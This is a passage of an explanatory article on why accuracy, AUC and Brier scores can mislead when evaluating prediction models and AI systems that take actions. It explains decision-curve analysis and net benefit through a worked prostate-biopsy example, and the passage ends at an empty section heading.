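# Why diagnostic accuracy metrics can mislead when evaluating AI systems that take actions

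## What do diagnostic accuracy metrics measure, and what do they assume?

Diagnostic accuracy metrics measure how well a test separates cases with a condition from cases without it. The cases can be patients who may have a disease, borrowers who may default, or emails that may be spam. An evaluator runs the test on a set of cases, establishes each case's true condition by a more reliable method, and counts how often the test result matches it. Sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and the area under the ROC curve all come from such counts. These metrics are standard in medicine, and machine-learning researchers use them to evaluate and compare models.

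Diagnostic accuracy metrics suit tests that only report on a case. But many AI systems recommend treatments, approve loans or carry out long tasks on a computer, and their actions affect what happens to the case and which cases come after it. A system can therefore do harm despite a high score, and its score can fall even when it does good. The first example is medical because medicine has dealt with this problem the longest.

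### A table of 1,000 men

Doctors often measure prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, to look for prostate cancer, but a raised level is only a hint. To find out whether a man has a high-grade (aggressive) cancer, a doctor has to do a biopsy, an invasive procedure that removes tissue from the prostate. A second test that picked out the men who need a biopsy would therefore be useful. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses such a test as a teaching example. Of the men with raised PSA, 10% have a high-grade cancer, and the test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. For 1,000 of these men, this gives the following counts, which statisticians call a confusion table.

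| | High-grade cancer | No high-grade cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 40 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 130 |
| Test negative | 60 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 870 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of men with the cancer who test positive: 40 out of 100, or 40%. Specificity is the share of men without it who test negative, 810 out of 900, or 90%. Both are calculated down a column of the table, where men are grouped by whether they have the cancer. Nobody yet knows which group a man belongs to when his result comes back, so he needs the proportions along a row instead. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, 40 out of 130, or about 31%. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, 810 out of 870, or about 93%. The test moves his risk from 10% to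 31% if he is positive, and to 7% if he is negative. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider the predictive values more relevant in the clinic for this reason.

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the test gets right. Here it is (40 + 810) out of 1,000, or 85%. A doctor who skipped the test and declared every man healthy would be right 900 times, for an accuracy of 90%, but would find no cancers. The rarer the condition, the more accurate it is to declare everyone healthy.

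Accuracy and the predictive values also change when the mix of cases changes, even if the test stays the same. If half of the 1,000 men had the cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 80% instead of 31%, and an accuracy of 65% instead of 85%. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* (2026) compared an AI system with radiologists' routine readings of scans from 959 men, 86.5% of whom turned out to have a significant cancer. At the usual cut-off, the radiologists had a specificity of only 20.9%, but because most of the men had cancer, their positive predictive value was 88.7% and their accuracy 85.9%. The AI system's accuracy was 84.0%. Labelling every man as having a significant cancer would have given an accuracy of 86.5%, higher than either.

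### From a yes-or-no test to a score

Most models produce a score or a probability, and someone then chooses the threshold above which a case counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more of the true cases but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold.

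The area under the curve, or AUC, condenses the plot into one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. A useless model has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. In the table above, pairing each of the 100 men who have the cancer with each of the 900 who do not gives 90,000 pairs. In 32,400 of these (40 × 810), the man with cancer tested positive and the other man tested negative, which is the right order. In 5,400 pairs (60 × 90), the order is wrong. The remaining 52,200 pairs are ties, because both men had the same result. The AUC is therefore (32,400 + 26,100) / 90,000, or 0.65.

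AUC measures discrimination, meaning how well a model's scores separate cases with the outcome from cases without it. It depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Vickers and colleagues illustrate this by dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The AUC stays the same, but a man whose risk is 40% is now told it is 4%, and he will probably decline a biopsy he should have.

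AUC does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, compared using the records of 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. Their AUCs were almost equal (0.776 for NICE Framingham and 0.771 for QRISK2-2011), but NICE Framingham overestimated risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, nearly twice the 110 that QRISK2-2011 would select.

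Better calibration can lower a model's accuracy. The 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues shows this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In data on 894 women, its AUC was 0.91, but its probabilities were too low: there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Correcting the probabilities left the AUC unchanged because the women stayed in the same order. At a threshold of 10%, sensitivity improved but accuracy got worse, probably because the correction moved some women with malignant tumours and more with benign ones over the threshold. Accuracy gives each extra false positive the same weight as each extra cancer detected, whereas a 10% threshold implies accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Net benefit weighs errors by this ratio, which avoids the contradiction of better calibration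 leading to a worse score.

In the same guidance, Van Calster and colleagues reject some researchers' conclusion that AUC is misleading whenever the condition is rare. They seem right, because AUC measures how well a model ranks cases whether the condition is common or rare, and a model that cannot rank cases is unlikely to help anyone choose between them. But no AUC value marks the point at which a model becomes useful, and Van Calster and colleagues hold that even good discrimination and good calibration together do not justify putting a model into practice.

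### Actions, policies and trajectories

The table of 1,000 men records whether each man had cancer on the day of the test, but not what a biopsy would do for him. To describe that, statisticians give each case two potential outcomes: Y1 if someone acts on the case, and Y0 if nobody does. For one of the men, Y1 could be his health in ten years if doctors take a biopsy and treat what they find, and Y0 his health then if they leave him alone. The difference, Y1 − Y0, is the treatment effect. It can be large, zero or negative. For example, a man with cancer may gain little if another illness is likely to kill him first.

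A confusion table requires one true label per case, but a treatment effect compares two outcomes per case, one for each possible decision. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that only the outcome of the decision actually made is recorded, so the other always has to be estimated.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, such as "biopsy every man who tests positive" or "biopsy every man with raised PSA". The term is common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with systems that act repeatedly. In the standard description, detailed in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an agent's policy picks an action for its current situation, and the environment returns a reward (a number for how good the result was) and a new situation. The whole sequence is a trajectory. For example, a software agent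 that books a trip produces a trajectory when it reads the request, searches for flights, picks one and pays. The policy's value is the average total reward over the trajectories it produces.

If rewards are left aside, the probability of a particular trajectory is a product with two kinds of factor:

P(trajectory) = p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Here s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the successive situations, and a₀ and a₁ are the actions. The π factors are the policy, which gives the probability of choosing each action in each situation. The p factors describe the environment, and all but the first depend on the action just taken. Changing the policy therefore changes which situations arise and how often. A test run on stored cases has no such influence, since the next case is the same whatever the result of the last one. Some systems fall in between. Murphy gives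 the example of a system that chooses which advertisement to show on a web page. Its choice affects whether the user clicks but, in the simple version of the problem, not which page comes next.

### Four assumptions behind case-by-case scoring

A score computed case by case rests on assumptions that evaluators seldom write down. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, by the statistician David Hand (2006), points out that comparisons of classifiers usually assume that future cases will come from the same distribution as the test cases, that the labels are right, and that all errors are equally serious. Hand suspected that the assumptions about distribution and the seriousness of errors are wrong more often than they are right. Most of his examples involve changes that the classifier did not cause, such as bank customers behaving differently when prices or the economy change.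 A system that acts can also cause changes itself, and these can make all four of the assumptions below false.

Accuracy metrics assume that the system's output does not change the label. This is a safe assumption for a diagnosis, because a patient either had cancer before the test or did not. It is much less safe for a prediction, because somebody may act on it before the event. Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her brakes will fail within a month, so she has them replaced and they do not fail. Anyone who compares the prediction with the outcome will count a false positive, although the warning was correct and may have saved her life. The mechanic was predicting Y0, the outcome without a repair, but the record contains Y1, the outcome with one.

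Case-by-case scoring also treats the cases as independent draws from a stable population. Under that assumption, an error affects only one case, and past performance is a fair guide to future performance. Neither holds along a trajectory, where each action can change which cases come next. Suppose a driver in an unfamiliar town has learned the correct turn at every junction on the route to the station. If she makes one wrong turn, she reaches junctions that are not on the route, and her excellent record on the route is no guide to what she will do there. Statisticians call such a difference between the cases in the test and the cases in use distribution shift. It often has an external cause, as in Hand's bank, but here the driver's own action caused it.

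These metrics also don't measure how much harm each error causes. Sensitivity counts every missed case equally, and specificity does the same for false alarms. Accuracy also counts a miss the same as a false alarm. When a test only produces reports, a person can often limit the harm by checking the serious ones before doing anything. A system that acts on its own output removes that check, and the harm from an error then depends on what the system did. For example, a program that clears unneeded files from a computer might wrongly delete a spare copy of a holiday photograph or the only copy of a student's thesis. Either error counts as one false positive and has the same effect on the program's specificity.

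Finally, the evaluator must know the label of every case. A system that acts often determines which labels can be learned. A bank finds out whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have, so it can count its mistaken acceptances but not its mistaken refusals. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. If only the 130 men with a positive test had a biopsy, the 60 missed cancers would disappear from the data. Every known cancer would be one that the test had found, so sensitivity would appear to be 100% when it is really 40%. Every man known to be free of cancer would be a false alarm, so specificity would appear to be zero. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) explains that checking only the positive results makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. Less extreme versions of the problem distort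 both metrics in the same directions.

### Where the metrics serve well

Comparing two readers of the same stored scans comes close to meeting all four conditions. The scans already exist, so a reading can't change what they show or which scan comes next. Tissue results or follow-up can supply the labels independently of either reader's opinion. The relative harm of misses and false alarms also matters less, because nobody acts on the readings, and a reader with both higher sensitivity and higher specificity is better however a doctor weighs the two errors. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (2025), a study of this type, 61 readers had an AUC of 0.882 without help and 0.916 with help from an AI system. The system alone reached 0.947. These figures are good evidence about who reads scans best, but they don't show whether using the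 system would spare men unnecessary biopsies or lengthen their lives, which depends on what doctors do with the readings.

Accurate prediction can also be enough when people already know what their action will achieve. Raji and colleagues use the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Umbrellas reliably keep people dry, and carrying one doesn't affect the weather, so the only unknown is whether it will rain. A more accurate forecast therefore leads to a better decision, and accuracy is the right thing to measure. A doctor considering a biopsy has a harder decision, because even a perfect test for cancer would not show how much a particular man would benefit from the procedure.

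## How does decision-curve analysis put a value on right and wrong decisions?

A doctor who relies on the second prostate test can miss a high-grade cancer, which may kill the man, or order an unnecessary biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis. Decision-curve analysis puts both mistakes on one scale, so the doctor can see whether acting on the test does more good than giving every man a biopsy or giving none. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the method in 2006 in the journal *Medical Decision Making*, and medical researchers now use it widely to judge whether a prediction model is worth using.

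### The threshold probability

Suppose a man has a probability p of high-grade cancer. If he has the cancer, a biopsy leaves him better off by some amount B, because doctors can treat the cancer early. If he does not have it, a biopsy leaves him worse off by some amount H. On average, a biopsy is worthwhile when the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected harm:

p × B ≥ (1 − p) × H

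The lowest probability that satisfies this is the threshold probability, pₜ. At that point the two sides are equal, which gives:

pₜ / (1 − pₜ) = H / B

The left-hand side is the odds at the threshold. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy, the odds are 1 to 9 and the threshold is 10%. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) sets out this derivation, following Vickers and Elkin. The derivation accounts for all four cells of the confusion table, because B is the difference between a true positive and a false negative, and H is the difference between a true negative and a false positive.

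A doctor can set the threshold without putting figures on B and H. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, which means a threshold of 10%. The same doctor might set a lower threshold for a younger man with children at school, who badly wants any cancer found early, and might set a higher one for a man who dislikes invasive procedures. A more effective treatment also lowers the threshold, because it makes B larger.

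### The net benefit of the prostate test

Net benefit is the share of all cases that are true positives, minus the share that are false positives, with the false positives multiplied by the odds at the threshold:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × pₜ / (1 − pₜ)

At a 10% threshold the odds are 1/9, so the net benefit of the prostate test is 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 1/9, or 0.03. Giving every man a biopsy is equivalent to using a test with 100% sensitivity and zero specificity, so its net benefit is 0.1 − 0.9 × 1/9, or zero. Giving no one a biopsy produces no true or false positives, so its net benefit is zero at every threshold.

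At a 5% threshold the odds fall to 1/19, and biopsying everyone now has a higher net benefit (0.053) than using the test (0.035). For someone who considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, biopsying everyone is better than relying on a test that misses 60 of every 100 cancers.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
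| Biopsy if the test is positive | 85% | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.018 |
| Biopsy for all | 10% | 0.053 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Biopsy for no one | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Biopsy for no one has the highest accuracy in the table but is not the best strategy at any of the three thresholds.

Net benefit is measured in true positives per case. A net benefit of 0.03 is equivalent to finding 30 cancers per 1,000 men with no unnecessary biopsies. The test finds 40 cancers but also leads to 90 unnecessary biopsies. Nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out one cancer found, so the 90 cancel out ten. The highest possible net benefit is the prevalence, here 0.1. Very different results can have the same net benefit. Finding 60 cancers with 270 unnecessary biopsies would also give 0.03, so researchers should report the counts as well.

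Where doctors already biopsy every man with raised PSA, a new test is meant to spare some of them the procedure. Dividing the test's gain in net benefit by the odds at the threshold gives the net number of biopsies avoided per man. At a 10% threshold, the odds are 1/9 and the test's gain over biopsy for all is 0.03, so the test avoids 0.03 ÷ (1/9) = 0.27 biopsies per man, or 27 per 100 men. The confusion table gives the same answer. Per 1,000 men, the test spares 810 healthy men a biopsy but misses 60 cancers. Each missed cancer counts as nine biopsies, so the net reduction is 810 − (60 × 9) = 270 biopsies.

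### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit on the vertical axis across a range of threshold probabilities on the horizontal axis. The line for acting on no one stays at zero. The line for acting on everyone starts at the prevalence and slopes down, reaching zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. To read the plot, a doctor finds the threshold that suits the patients in question and looks for the highest line at that point.

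The line for the prostate test crosses the line for biopsy for all at a threshold of 6.9%, which is the risk of cancer after a negative result. It drops below zero at 30.8%, which is the risk after a positive result. Between those two thresholds, the test is the best of the three strategies. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that the same rule holds for any model. Using a model beats acting on everyone when the people it marks as low-risk have an actual risk below the threshold, and it beats acting on no one when the people it marks as high-risk have an actual risk above it.

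For a model that produces probabilities, everyone whose predicted risk reaches the threshold counts as positive, so sensitivity and specificity change with the threshold. Vickers and colleagues' guide includes an invented model of this kind, with an AUC of 0.79, for the same population of men. The model has the highest net benefit at thresholds from about 2% or 3% up to 20%. The plot stops at 20% because Vickers and colleagues think no one could reasonably require a higher risk before agreeing to a prostate biopsy. At a 10% threshold, using the model avoids about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men, compared with 27 for the test.

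The curve also shows the damage done by dividing every prediction by ten, even though the AUC stays at 0.79. Only a man whose original predicted risk was 100% would then reach a threshold of 10%, so no one would have a biopsy, and the model's net benefit would fall from about 0.044 to zero. Smaller calibration errors can also make a model worse than having none. If its predictions are too low, it leaves some people untreated whose risk is above the threshold, and its curve can fall below the line for acting on everyone. If they are too high, it selects people whose risk is below the threshold, and its curve can fall below zero. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* cites a finding by Robert Nam and colleagues that a prostate biopsy model had a lower net benefit than giving every man a biopsy, because it underestimated the risk of cancer.

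### The costs hidden in accuracy and AUC

Accuracy and AUC contain no explicit costs, but anyone who uses them to choose a model for making decisions accepts certain costs without seeing them. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, bring these costs out by expressing each metric in terms of regret. Regret is the average cost of a model's errors, compared with a model that makes none. If c is the threshold probability, a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c:

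regret at c = c × (share of false positives) + (1 − c) × (share of false negatives)

Net benefit equals prevalence − regret / (1 − c), so at any given threshold the strategy with the highest net benefit also has the lowest regret. Other metrics measure regret at different thresholds or average it over many. The last two metrics in the table score predicted probabilities directly.

| Metric | Thresholds at which it measures regret |
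|---|---|
| Net benefit | One threshold, chosen by the user |
| Accuracy | 50% only |
| AUC | The model's own predicted risks, weighted by how many cases have each one |
| Brier score | All thresholds from 0 to 100%, weighted equally |
| Log loss | All thresholds from 0 to 100%, with more weight near the two ends |

Accuracy equals 1 minus twice the regret at a threshold of 50%. For the prostate test, 9% of the men are false positives and 6% are false negatives, so the regret is 0.075 and the accuracy is 85%. A threshold of 50% implies that an unnecessary biopsy is as bad as a missed cancer, which hardly any patient would accept.

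The result for AUC goes back to a 2009 paper by David Hand. If a model is well calibrated, then

AUC = 1 − (average regret) / (2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence))

where the average runs over all the cases, and the threshold for each case is that case's own predicted risk. The prostate test assigns only two risks, 6.9% to the 870 men who test negative and 30.8% to the 130 who test positive. The average regret is 0.063, and 1 − 0.063 / 0.18 gives the same AUC of 0.65 as counting pairs. But 87% of the weight falls on a threshold of 6.9%, simply because 87% of the men test negative. No doctor or patient chose that threshold, and a different test would have been judged at different ones. When two models are compared by AUC, each is therefore assessed under its own view of how bad it is to miss a cancer.

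Van Calster and colleagues' defence of AUC is compatible with this, since they value it as a description of how well a model ranks cases. Flores and colleagues also see a use for it in decisions. A hospital with a limited number of intensive-care beds needs to rank patients, and AUC is suitable when the number of beds varies. AUC is a poor guide when doctors can decide about each patient separately, as with biopsies.

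Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to check which metrics researchers used in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML, a leading machine learning conference; FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability; and CHIL, which covers health. Accuracy was the most common metric at ICML and FAccT, where more than half of the papers on binary classifiers reported it, and AUC came second. At CHIL, AUC was the most common. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score or log loss. The language model will have misread some papers, but probably not enough to change such a lopsided result.

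### The dispute over the Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts, and many statisticians recommend it because it reflects both discrimination and calibration. It is also a proper score, which means that no predictions score better on average than the true probabilities.

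Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that these qualities do not make the Brier score a good way to choose a test for patients. In their main example, surgeons want to know whether a cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes, as it has in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, but missing the spread lets the cancer return, so a low threshold is appropriate. One test has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, and the other has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. Both have an AUC of 0.725.

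| Strategy | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove nodes if the specific test is positive | 0.14 | 0.098 |
| Remove nodes if the sensitive test is positive | 0.41 | 0.169 |
| Remove nodes from everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 |
| Remove nodes from no one | 0.20 | 0 |

The specific test has by far the best Brier score, yet using it is worse than removing the nodes from everyone. These Brier scores treat each test result as a prediction of 0 or 100%, which is a harsh way to score a yes-or-no test. But the specific test still has the better score when the predictions are the actual risks after each result (0.117 against 0.139). Assel and colleagues found a similar problem with two badly calibrated models. The model that underestimated risk had a better Brier score than the one that overestimated it, although overestimating does less harm when a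 missed case is the worse error.

The explanation is that the Brier score averages over all thresholds, giving 80% as much weight as 5%, even though no surgeon would wait for an 80% risk before removing the nodes. Flores and colleagues accept this criticism but propose repairing the score instead of dropping it. Their bounded version averages regret only over the thresholds that experts consider plausible. To calculate it, a researcher replaces any prediction outside that range with the nearest endpoint and works out the squared errors, then subtracts the squared errors that perfect predictions would have after the same adjustment and divides by the width of the range. When Flores and colleagues reproduced the comparisons by Assel and colleagues, the bounded score ranked the options much as net benefit at a 5% threshold did.

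They also tested it on a decision with a disputed threshold, whether to offer the drug tamoxifen to women at raised risk of breast cancer. Sources put the threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Of four models, one that the researchers had trained with a 2% threshold in mind had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others) and a slightly lower AUC than the best model on that measure (0.591 against 0.606). But it had the best bounded score between 1.66% and 3% (0.00055 against 0.00066). Someone choosing by AUC or the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the model best suited to the decision.

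Little of the original dispute remains. Assel and colleagues never objected to using the Brier score early in model development, and they acknowledged that a version with unequal costs might work well. Both sides now want experts to set the range of thresholds. The bounded score is more convenient when a researcher needs a single number, for example to choose among hundreds of candidate models. A decision curve is more informative when there are only a few models, because it shows whether the best choice changes within the range.

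Another limitation of the ordinary Brier score, however it is used, is that its value depends on how predictable the outcomes are, as Hoessly (2026) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. If every patient truly has a 50% risk, perfect predictions have an expected Brier score of 0.25. If true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, perfect predictions score about 0.17. A lower score in one hospital than in another therefore does not show that the model works better there.

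### The measures that current guidance recommends

The final version of Van Calster and colleagues' guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. It assesses 32 measures against two criteria. A measure should be proper, and it should either describe statistical performance alone or correctly account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria and fourteen meet one. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is popular in machine learning, meets neither. It ignores true negatives, which are the healthy people correctly spared an intervention.

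Measures based on the confusion table, including accuracy, are improper at almost every threshold that doctors would use. The exceptions are a threshold of 50% and, for some measures, a threshold equal to the prevalence. The guidance recommends that researchers always report four things:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed frequencies
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
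- a plot of the predicted probabilities, shown separately for people with and without the outcome

The first two help researchers see what is wrong with a model. Poor discrimination suggests that it needs better predictors, while poor calibration suggests that it does not fit the population. Only the third bears directly on whether doctors should use the model. Several of the guidance's authors, including Vickers, developed or promoted decision-curve analysis, so their support for it is not independent evidence. But the argument for accounting for the harm of wrong decisions does not depend on who makes it, and the guidance also allows other measures that do so.

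### When the threshold is unknown or disputed

Net benefit depends on a threshold that someone has to choose, and critics can call that choice subjective. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* replies that no one can use a model without a threshold. A predicted risk of 40% does not help a man decide about a biopsy if nobody can tell whether 40% is high or low. This is a good answer for a doctor and patient, who can discuss what matters to them, but it is less helpful to a researcher who has to evaluate a model years earlier, for patients with many different preferences.

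Researchers usually deal with disagreement about the threshold by agreeing on a range. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (*BMJ*, 2024), Richard Riley and colleagues advise choosing the range before the analysis, in discussion with clinical experts and groups of patients. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, clinicians from several countries chose a range of 5% to 40% for advanced surgery. Van Calster and colleagues found that the model had a higher net benefit than either default strategy throughout that range, so the clinicians could disagree about the threshold and still agree to use the model. At a threshold of 10%, the model's net benefit was only slightly higher than that of giving every woman advanced surgery (0.44 versus 0.43), but the difference is equivalent to sparing 13 women in every 100 an unnecessary advanced operation.

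When the curves cross within the range of reasonable thresholds, the best strategy depends on the patient's threshold. If reasonable thresholds for a prostate biopsy run from 5% to 20%, the test in the running example is the best strategy for most of them, but not for men with a threshold below 6.9%. The test is therefore useful only for patients who are less worried about missing a cancer. Researchers sometimes avoid this conclusion by finding the thresholds at which their model does best and recommending those to patients. But the threshold should come from the harms and benefits of the intervention, which do not depend on the model.

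Even with an agreed range of threshold probabilities, net benefit assumes that the benefits and harms of treatment are much the same for all patients, apart from differences in their preferences, as Assel and colleagues note. But a true positive may add decades to one man's life and very little to another's.

### Missing confidence intervals

Few published decision curves have confidence intervals, although *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) included a way to calculate them. The omission is partly deliberate. Vickers and other defenders of the method say that a doctor has to decide about the next patient with whatever evidence exists today. They compare the doctor to someone who must take one of two bus routes home, with average recorded times of 30 and 35 minutes. They argue that the sensible choice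 is the 30-minute route, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Van Calster and colleagues ask for confidence intervals where possible on the other measures they recommend, but exempt measures of clinical utility and describe the question as a matter of debate. Hoessly disagrees and advises researchers to show the uncertainty.

How much this matters depends on the size of the study. Suppose a study of 200 men found the same rates as the running example. At a 10% threshold, the test's advantage over biopsy for all would be 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.006 to 0.066. The data would be compatible with anything from a small loss to a large gain. With 1,000 men, the interval would narrow to between 0.014 and 0.046.

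The bus argument works for someone who must choose now and can freely switch routes tomorrow. But a hospital adopting a new test has to pay for it and train people to use it, and it can often wait for a larger study. The interval can help the hospital judge whether waiting is worthwhile, though the hospital should not use it to choose which strategy to follow in the meantime.

The burden of the test itself can also affect whether it is worth using, so Vickers and Elkin's original method subtracts a quantity called test harm from the net benefit. The researcher asks how many patients a doctor would be willing to test to find one cancer if the test were perfect, and the test harm is the reciprocal of that number. If the answer were 50, the test harm would be 0.02, and the prostate test's net benefit at a 10% threshold would fall from 0.03 to 0.01.

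### Cost curves and changes in prevalence

Computer scientists developed a similar tool, the cost curve, which plots the expected cost of a model's errors against the relative cost of the two kinds of error. Millard and colleagues compared decision curves with a type of cost curve called the Brier curve, because the area under it is the Brier score. The two curves have the same horizontal axis and identify the same model as best at every threshold, so switching to Brier curves has no advantage for the question decision curves were designed to answer.

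Net benefit and Brier curves differ when someone compares or adds up results across thresholds. Net benefit fixes the value of a true positive at 1, whatever the threshold, and lets the harm of a false positive vary. A Brier curve fixes the sum of the harms from a false positive and a false negative. Millard and colleagues found that neither assumption holds in general. Younger men, for example, may have a lower threshold for a prostate biopsy because they have more years to gain from finding a cancer and a lower risk of complications. In that case both harms change, and their sum need not stay the same. A researcher who wants to combine results for younger and older men has to work out the harms for each group.

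Millard and colleagues suggest a useful addition from cost curves, which is to add a line to a decision curve showing the highest net benefit the model could reach if someone corrected its calibration without changing how it ranks patients. If this line is far above the model's own curve, recalibration might be enough. If the line itself is low, the model needs better predictors.

Some versions of the cost curve also show what happens when prevalence changes, which a standard decision curve does not. Suppose a specialist clinic uses the prostate test on men of whom 30% have a high-grade cancer, instead of 10%, and the sensitivity and specificity stay the same. At a 10% threshold, the test's net benefit would be 0.11, and that of biopsying every man would be 0.22. The test was the best strategy in the original population, but in the clinic it would be much worse than biopsying every man. A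 decision curve therefore describes a model in one population, and researchers need to recalculate it before anyone uses the model elsewhere.

### Decisions with more than two options

Net benefit assumes a choice between acting and not acting, but a single prediction often informs several decisions. A doctor who knows a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease might recommend exercise at a low risk, more frequent check-ups at a higher risk and statins above 10%. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding up or averaging the net benefits at the different thresholds gives the wrong answer. Each net benefit is measured in true positives, but a true positive is worth more when the treatment is more effective. If a lifestyle programme prevents half as many cardiovascular events as statins do, its net benefit should count for half as much.

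The same problem arises with a single treatment when patients have different thresholds. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues imagine two groups of equal size, one with a threshold of 10% and the other with 11%. The decision hardly matters for the first group but is a matter of life or death for the second. A plain average weights the two groups equally, although almost everything at stake is in the second.

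Their solution, the continuous net benefit, is a weighted total across thresholds, with larger weights where more is at stake. If every threshold has equal weight, comparing two models by continuous net benefit is the same as comparing their log loss. If the weights are highest at 50% and fall to zero at both ends, it is the same as comparing their Brier scores. Most medical thresholds are far from 50%, so this weighting also shows why the Brier score can be a poor guide to clinical value.

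Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the method to two models of cardiovascular risk, using data from the Framingham Heart Study in the United States. One model used only facts a patient can easily provide, such as age and smoking, and the other used more predictors. For lifestyle advice and monitoring, the fuller model had a continuous net benefit of 8.2 per 100 people, compared with 7.7 for the simpler one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.3 to 0.8. The researchers chose the weights after talking to a clinician, and other weights would have given different figures. They recommend the method as a supplement to the decision curve when no one can list the separate decisions or tell in advance which patients have which threshold.

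## Does a good prediction show whom to treat, and when?

A model can estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack. To decide on treatment, a doctor also needs to know how much the treatment would lower that risk and whether the prediction comes early enough to act on. AUC and calibration don't measure either of these.

### The patients who gain most from treatment

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the example of a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by 10% in relative terms but causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of the people who take it. Suppose the side effect is as bad as a heart attack. A patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack then gains exactly as much as he loses, because 10% of 10% is 1%. In general, the drug is worth taking when:

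risk × relative reduction ≥ 1%

The threshold probability is therefore 1% divided by the relative reduction. It is 10% for this drug and would be 5% for a drug that lowered the risk by 20%.

If the drug lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, the patients at highest risk gain the most, and a model that ranks patients by risk also ranks them by benefit. But drugs often work better in some people than in others. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 patients:

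| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a heart attack without the drug | 20% | 8% |
| Relative reduction from the drug | 2% | 25% |
| Heart attacks prevented if all 1,000 take it | 4 | 20 |
| Serious side effects if all 1,000 take it | 10 | 10 |
| Net number of serious events prevented | −6 | 10 |

A doctor who uses the 10% threshold will treat group A, which the drug harms, and not group B, which it would help. A better risk model would not prevent this, because both risks are already exactly right. A better estimate of the drug's average effect would not prevent it either. Across the two groups, the drug would prevent 24 of 280 heart attacks, a reduction of about 9%. That gives a threshold of about 12%, and a doctor who used it would make the same mistake.

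A standard decision curve for these 2,000 patients ranks the options in reverse order. At a 10% threshold, the net benefit is 0.056 for treating group A alone, 0.044 for treating everyone and −0.011 for treating group B alone. But treating group B alone prevents a net ten serious events, treating everyone prevents a net four, and treating group A alone causes a net six. This happens because net benefit gives every true positive the same value, even when the drug is unlikely to prevent that patient's heart attack. The guide mentions another version of decision-curve analysis for models that predict each patient's benefit from treatment instead of their risk. Building such a model requires estimating treatment effects, which is much harder than estimating risk.

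### Outcomes that treatment has already changed

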